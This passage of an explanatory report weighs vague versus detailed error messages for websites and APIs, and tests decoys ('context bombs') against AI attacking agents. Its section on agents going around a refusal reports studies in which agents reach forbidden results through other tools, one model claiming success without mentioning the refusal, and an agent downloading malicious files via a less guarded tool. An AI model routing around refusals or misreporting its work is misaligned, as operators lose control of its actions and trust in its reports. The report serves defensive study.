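The lures cut the average number of objectives reached per run by 91%, from 2.48 to 0.23. The share of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 99% (70 of 71) to 19% (13 of 70). Press coverage, such as *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026), described the first result as a cut in attack success of up to 91%, and also reported that the lures made a successful attack 23 times as expensive.

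The amount spent on the model per objective reached rose from $1.33 to $31.10. Each run cost only 1.6 to 3.9 times as much, and the rest of the increase came from the runs reaching far fewer objectives. Even $31 is a small expense for a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars.

The nine lures together cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to none for GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. The fake report, which labelled real targets as decoys, cut them to two by itself. But OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight out of ten runs with all the lures in place. According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, a longer version of its report, Astra reached its objectives sooner when it found the fake report. Tracebit admits that it is "naturally biased" and has found more capable models harder to deceive.

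The delays may be useful even when the attack succeeds. The encrypted files increased GLM 5.3's average time to reach its first objective from 4 to 31 minutes, though all ten runs reached it. If defenders take an hour on average to notice an attack, the chance of reaching that objective unseen falls from about 94% to 59%. If an alert from the decoy cuts the average detection time to ten minutes, the chance falls to about 4%.

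### Why the results differ so much

| Defence | Can the agent still reach the real weakness? | Success without decoys | Success with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | Yes | 46 of 48 runs | 38 of 48 |
| AgentSnare | Yes | 29 of 60 pairings | 0 of 60 |
| Isolated copy, against ARTEX on new tasks | Only until the router identifies it | 15 of 20 tasks | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key in place of a leak | No | 0 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
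| All nine context bombs | Yes | 70 of 71 runs | 13 of 70 |

AgentTrap and AgentSnare both leave the real weakness open, but the weakness in AgentTrap's test was much easier to exploit. Agents in that test nearly always succeeded when there was no defence, so an agent could visit the decoy and still have time to take the flag. In AgentSnare's test, attacks failed about half the time even without decoys, so an agent that lost half its actions to a decoy was much less likely to finish.

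The decoys also differed in depth, from AgentTrap's single page beside the real one to AgentSnare's whole computer, which gave the agent more to investigate at every step. The choice of models adds to the spread in results, since the context bombs would look weak if tested only on Astra and perfect if tested only on Kimi.

The large drops show that deception can beat doing nothing, but not that it can replace patching. CVE-Bench's flaws are public and have public fixes, so patches would have stopped the attacks too. Deception is more useful against flaws the defender doesn't know about. Roh and colleagues' AI planners weren't told where the flaws were, and listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. In the runs where the plan omitted it, the router still identified ARTEX in time, through a decoy or an attack on another listed place.

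### Honest users, striking back and upkeep

A false reply can lead an honest user to act on something untrue, while a vague error leaves them stuck. If Roh and colleagues' router misclassified a customer as an attacker, it would send them to a fake copy of the application and never move them back. Any order they placed would exist only in the copy. The router never misclassified an automated visitor in 117 test runs, but its error rate could still be 2% or 3%. That visitor also only followed links and never logged in, searched or uploaded anything. On a site with 100,000 visitors a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 would send ten people a day to the fake application.

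AI agents that work for legitimate customers may be especially easy to catch by mistake. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key, but it read the debugging page, used the "leaked" key it found there instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with a reversible measure, such as a 15-minute block. The fake report in Tracebit's test could also mislead a new employee about which systems are real.

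AgentTrap's request for the agent's API key comes close to striking back. A defender who uses the key, rather than just receiving it, enters somebody's account. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers and has no general exception for victims of an attack. The key may also be stolen, in which case the account belongs to another victim. Decoys that only mislead and detect attackers and cut off their access on the defender's own systems avoid most of this problem.

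The decoys take fairly little computing power to run. AgentSnare's small model runs on one graphics card and typically replies in about 0.16 seconds. Planning the decoys for one application cost Roh and colleagues about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes. But a defender has to update the decoys when the application changes, or they will stop matching it. The decoys are also extra software with flaws of their own. Ghifiardi had to fix a flaw in one experiment's monitoring hub through which it could be made to reach other internal machines.

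Even specialists find it hard to keep a fake environment convincing. Tracebit builds simulated companies with about 300 cloud resources each, but agents have still spotted that the cloud was fake. It expects its published techniques to end up in future models' training data, so it will have to keep testing and replacing them.

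## What vague errors and limits cost legitimate users

Most of the people and programs that receive an error from a website aren't attacking it. The last of the five premises in the case for reducing feedback is that they can bear losing it. How much they lose depends on whether they are customers logging in, developers building on a service, operators running one, or AI agents doing ordinary work.

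### A customer who has forgotten

Suppose a customer returns to a shop after a year and knows they used one of three email addresses and one of four passwords. If the shop has separate messages for a wrong address and a wrong password, the customer finds the right pair in 3.5 tries on average and six at most. With one message for both, it takes 6.5 tries on average and twelve at most. The single message adds only three tries on average because the customer's lists are short, whereas it adds hundreds of thousands for the attacker in the earlier example.

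A customer who used a fourth address, or never had an account, is worse off. Separate messages for an unknown address and a wrong password would make this clear after three tries. With one message for both, all twelve tries fail, and the customer still doesn't know whether to look for another password or open an account. The password-reset page may not help either. If it promises a link only "if this address has an account", the customer can't tell a slow email from one that will never come. The shop can fix this by emailing every address entered, including those without an account. It then needs to cap emails per address, or people could use the form to pester strangers.

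OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for web developers, has given conflicting advice on error messages. Its *Handle all Errors and Exceptions* lists account information among the things that error responses should not disclose. In an older list, *C10* (2018), OWASP recommends that messages stay "verbose enough to enable the proper user response". For a forgotten login, the proper response depends on whether the account exists, so a site can't fully follow both recommendations.

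A site can decide whether to use vague login errors by considering whether having an account there is private. It probably is at a clinic. At a forum that displays its members' names, a vague error protects nothing and still inconveniences members.

A login page can point out that caps lock is on, or that an email address lacks an "@", without weakening security, because these hints depend only on the visitor's own input.

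### Locked accounts and busy servers

If a customer has four passwords and doesn't remember which one a site uses, a lockout after three failures would shut them out one time in four, whenever the right password is the last one they try. A higher limit avoids that. It also means that someone who knows a username must enter more wrong passwords to lock the owner out deliberately. At the 60 requests a second that the Perplexity agent sent, an attacker could lock 36 accounts a minute under NIST's limit of 100 failures, and 720 a minute under a limit of five.

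Temporary locks don't solve the problem. If five failures lock an account for 15 minutes, an attacker can keep it locked all day with 480 requests. That is one every three minutes, far too few to trigger most rate limits.

A lockout can be more confusing when the site reports it as "wrong username or password", because an owner who enters the right password concludes that it is wrong. The site can email the owner to explain the lock without revealing it to anybody else. It can also count failures separately for browsers that have logged in to the account before. Wrong guesses from strangers then don't lock the owner out on their usual laptop, though an attacker who steals that laptop also gets its separate allowance of guesses.

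Delays use up server capacity. The number of replies waiting at any moment is the request rate multiplied by the delay. At 60 requests a second, a fixed response time of 300 milliseconds keeps 18 replies waiting, which is a trivial load. A progressive delay that has reached 15 minutes would keep 54,000 waiting, and a server that held a connection open for each could run out. The server can instead refuse the request immediately and use HTTP's standard Retry-After header to state when the client may try again.

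The dummy password check for unknown names also adds load to the server. In the earlier example, it raised the processor time for each such request from 5 to 105 milliseconds. At 60 of these requests a second, the server needs more than six processor cores instead of about a third of one. An attacker can send many such requests to slow the site for everyone, so a site that adds dummy checks also needs a rate limit that applies before them.

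### Correlation IDs

When a program uses somebody else's service through an API, an interface for programs, a vague error such as "something went wrong" leaves the developer guessing whether the fault is theirs. Swagger's *Problem Details (RFC 9457)* lists the results as frustration, slower and more expensive integration, and customers who leave for a more stable API. The list is plausible, though Swagger makes tools for building APIs and so has an interest in the subject.

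The usual remedy is a correlation ID, a code in the public reply that points to the full private log entry. An OWASP checklist rule, *7.4.1 A generic message is shown when an unexpected error occurs*, requires a generic message for unexpected or security-sensitive errors, "potentially with a unique ID" that support staff can use to investigate. The rule applies at all three of the checklist's levels of strictness. *Error Handling Cheat Sheet*, a copy of another OWASP guide, also describes sending the client a generic response and keeping the full error on the server.

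The server creates a code when a request arrives and adds it to every log entry about that request. If the request fails, the reply includes the code. The developer gives it to support staff, who search the log for it and find the real error.

The code changes with each reply, so failures are no longer byte-for-byte identical. This does no harm if the code is random, has a fixed length and appears on every failure. A code that counts upwards would reveal how many requests the site handles, and one that the server computed from the type of error would let attackers tell errors apart again.

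When an error response contains only a correlation ID, developers have to ask the support desk about faults they could have fixed themselves. Correcting a date format, which takes a minute with a clear message, has to wait until the desk answers. Staff also have to check who is asking, or an attacker could get the withheld detail from them.

The log also becomes more sensitive. MITRE tells developers to consider what would happen if an attacker could read the log, and never to store passwords in it. In one case it lists, a program wrote an administrator's credentials to a log that anyone on the machine could read.

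### Errors written for programs

In 2023 the web's standards body published a common format for error messages that programs can read, numbered RFC 9457. Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal (2023), in *Problem Details for HTTP APIs*, explain that a status code often says too little and that programs, unlike people, have trouble reading an error page. Their format is a short list of labelled fields:

- *type*, an address that identifies the kind of problem and ideally leads to documentation on how to solve it
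- *title*, a short summary that stays the same each time
- *status*, the status code
- *detail*, an explanation of this particular failure
- *instance*, an identifier for this particular failure, which can serve as a correlation ID

In one of their examples, a shop refuses an order and returns an error titled "You do not have enough credit.", along with the balance, the price and links for topping up the account. In another, it rejects a form and lists each faulty field with the rule it broke, such as "must be a positive integer". Both responses are diagnoses in the sense used earlier. They let a client repair its request without human help, and would let an attacking agent do the same.

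OWASP gave errors more prominence in 2025 by adding "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), the entry covers applications that fail to prevent an unusual situation, fail to notice it or respond badly to it. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* lists 24 types of weakness under the entry. They include CWE-209, which covers error messages with sensitive information, and "failing open", where a security check breaks down and the program lets the request through.

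These two sets of advice conflict less than they appear to. Nottingham and colleagues say their format is not a debugging tool and warn against exposing implementation details such as a stack dump, a listing of what the program was doing when it failed. OWASP's guide for developers also rules out stack traces. Both therefore keep facts about the system out of replies, but they differ on whether a reply should diagnose the problem. Nottingham and colleagues want an explanation that helps the client correct it, while OWASP's guide recommends a generic message.

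### What a vague message costs an AI agent

Advice for people who build tools for AI agents strongly favors error messages that explain what went wrong. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* cites the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, which treats errors as feedback a model can use to correct itself and retry. It also cites Anthropic's guide for tool authors, which recommends specific, actionable error responses.

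The study also measured how much explanations in error messages help. It made one tool call fail in each of 168 tasks, then gave five OpenAI models different error messages from the same starting point. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that the models still completed.

| What went wrong | "Operation failed." | Cause stated | Cause and the right next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 |
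| Missing required field | 86 | 88 | 88 |
| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| Non-existent item | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Rate limit reached | 59 | 5 | 88 |

When the fault lay in the agent's own request, the explanation hardly mattered, because the agent could work out the correction from its request and the list of tools. Capable agents can therefore do without the date field's hint, but an attacking agent that has the documentation probably can too. An attacker facing an unfamiliar site has no such list, so the result may not apply there.

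Explanations mattered when the agent couldn't see the cause, as with an expired login. The 59% for the rate limit is misleading because a repeated call in the test succeeded immediately, so an agent that ignored the problem and tried again did well. On a real service, the same behaviour would send more traffic to a server that was already limiting requests. A site that hides its rate limit behind a generic failure may get more retries from well-meaning agents, and an attacker can still find the limit by counting requests.

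A detailed message can also be worse than a short one. Half of the suggestions in the surveyed servers' messages depended on something the server couldn't know, such as whether the reader could run commands. When a login had expired, advice to run a terminal command cut the share of tasks that agents completed from 82% to 45%, even though they had a login tool. GPT-6 Astra's share fell to 6% because it usually left the user to fix the login.

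In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sort errors by what the agent should do next. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct it if the error names a bad value, and stop and inform the user if it lacks permission. Some errors, such as a missing file, don't determine the next step. Their software guesses the type of error from its text and adds a sentence of guidance to the conversation. On one public test, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. On a second test, it made no measurable difference. If every error had the same text, such software could not tell the types apart.

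A server could send only the type of error. With three possible types, each reply carries at most 1.6 bits. That is still too much for a padding check, where one bit was enough for an attack, but it is safe where the type doesn't depend on anything secret.

### Agents that go around a refusal

A vague refusal can also make an honest agent less safe. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in scenarios where an agent's first tool call failed but another tool could produce the same result. On average across the models, agents used the other tool in 16% of runs when told that a policy forbade the action and in 46% when given no reason, about as often as after a technical fault.

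If a company reports its refusals as generic failures, its own agents may break its rules nearly three times as often. They mistake an unexplained failure for a broken tool and try to finish the job, without any hostile intent.

The other danger is a refusal that suggests an alternative. When Lian and colleagues added one sentence to the refusal naming another tool, seven of the nine models reached the forbidden result in 46% to 100% of runs. In a trial with real software, one model did so in nine runs out of ten, and each time it told the user that the task had succeeded without mentioning the refusal. The same sentence was good advice, however, when it followed a genuine fault.

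On four of the models, deleting the suggestion only from refusals cut the rate for high-risk actions from 63% to 18%. Agents still recovered from genuine faults in 82% of runs, down from 83%. The rate fell to zero when the software also recorded each forbidden result and blocked every other route to it. That follows from the design, and it requires software that can recognise the result. Refusals should state plainly that a rule forbids the action and suggest nothing else.

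*Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, September 2026) describes an agent that switched to a less guarded tool for fetching pages after a hostile website refused a request from a guarded one without giving a reason. The agent downloaded a malicious file in six of eight runs, though it never ran the file. The downloads stopped once the guarded tool returned a structured warning that the site looked hostile and that the agent shouldn't try other tools. These were informal tests by the tool's own developer, but they fit the finding that agents respond to a stated reason.

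Agents also often switch tools after ordinary faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that faults hardly changed how often agents used tools, but did change which tool they called next. Agents in one set-up, built on OpenAI's software, repeated the failed call only 18% of the time. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) distinguishes recovery that completes a task from recovery that also keeps its security protections. Patel and Pai found in *VATS* (2026) that agents follow instructions in error messages more readily than the same instructions in ordinary replies.

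Refusals also cost money. In *Permission Denied* (2026), Davidovich, Amar and colleagues ran twelve coding agents on 89 programming tasks, with and without restrictions that companies commonly impose. The agents received no explanation of the rules. A blocked web address, for example, returned only a 403 code. Under the strictest rules, every agent's success rate fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

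Seven of the tasks had become impossible, and the success rate on the other 82 fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents usually ran out of time or produced wrong solutions rather than giving up early, and runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 refused attempts. Davidovich and colleagues didn't vary the wording of the refusals, and part of the loss would remain even with perfect explanations.

### Giving some callers more detail

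A service can give some callers more detail than others, but every way of doing this still gives some useful detail to an attacker who has a stolen account or opens a free one.

The simplest way to spare legitimate users from vague errors is to explain errors only to callers who have signed in. Developers lose little, because their programs usually sign in already. But an attacker can read the same explanations with a free account, or see whatever the owner would see with a stolen one. Requiring sign-in also gives the site a record of which account caused which failures. Like limits on each account, this works best where accounts are hard to open. It can't help on a login page, where users haven't signed in yet.

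A service can also explain what is wrong with the caller's input without revealing anything about its internals. A workable test is whether the server could write the explanation from the request and its published rules, without looking at stored data, files or keys. "Must be a positive integer" passes, but "No such order" fails because the server has to look up the order. The server can return the same "not found" for an order that doesn't exist and one that belongs to somebody else, which HTTP explicitly allows. An attacker with a free account would learn only the format rules, which are usually public. If only one organisation runs the application, the rules may be private, and the organisation can send them to its developers directly.

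A separate test system with invented data can show full error messages, so developers can reproduce a fault and read the details, unless the fault depends on real data. If anyone can join, though, an attacker gets something close to a private copy of the software, including those messages. The attacker wouldn't learn real usernames or orders as long as the test and live systems share no data, passwords or keys. Limiting access to approved customers reduces the risk but delays new customers.

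Finally, a site can tighten its limits as a caller looks more suspicious, so that most people never notice them. But because attacks are rare, most of the sessions it flags may be honest. Suppose 100 of a million daily sessions are attacks, and a detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of honest sessions. It flags 99 attacks and 9,999 honest sessions, so only about one flagged session in a hundred is an attack. The response therefore has to be mild, such as a longer wait or an extra check. Attackers can also avoid being flagged. A stolen account starts with its owner's good record, which can make an attacker look legitimate, and an attacker with many free accounts can keep each one below the threshold. When the waits begin, the attacker also learns roughly where that threshold is.

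### One failed request

Suppose a program asks a shop to move the delivery of order 5521 to "14/03/2027". The shop expects the year first and checks the date before looking up the order. The table shows what each audience would receive.

| | Public, not signed in | Signed-in developer | Private log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status code | 400, as for every failure | 422, invalid content | Both the code sent and the internal error |
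| Message | "The request could not be completed." | "Use the form year-month-day." | The full error from the date-handling code |
| Faulty field | Not given | Delivery date | Delivery date, with the value sent |
| Whether order 5521 exists | Not given | Not given, because the date check comes first | Not recorded, for the same reason |
| Software version and file paths | Not given | Not given | Recorded |
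| Reply time | 300 ms, as for every failure | 300 ms, as for every failure | The actual processing time |
| Correlation ID | Random code | The same code | The same code, as the search key |
| Passwords and keys | Never | Never | Never |

An attacker who opened a free account and sent this request would learn the date format but nothing about the order. An attacker with a stolen account and a correctly formatted date could change the owner's deliveries, however the error messages were worded.
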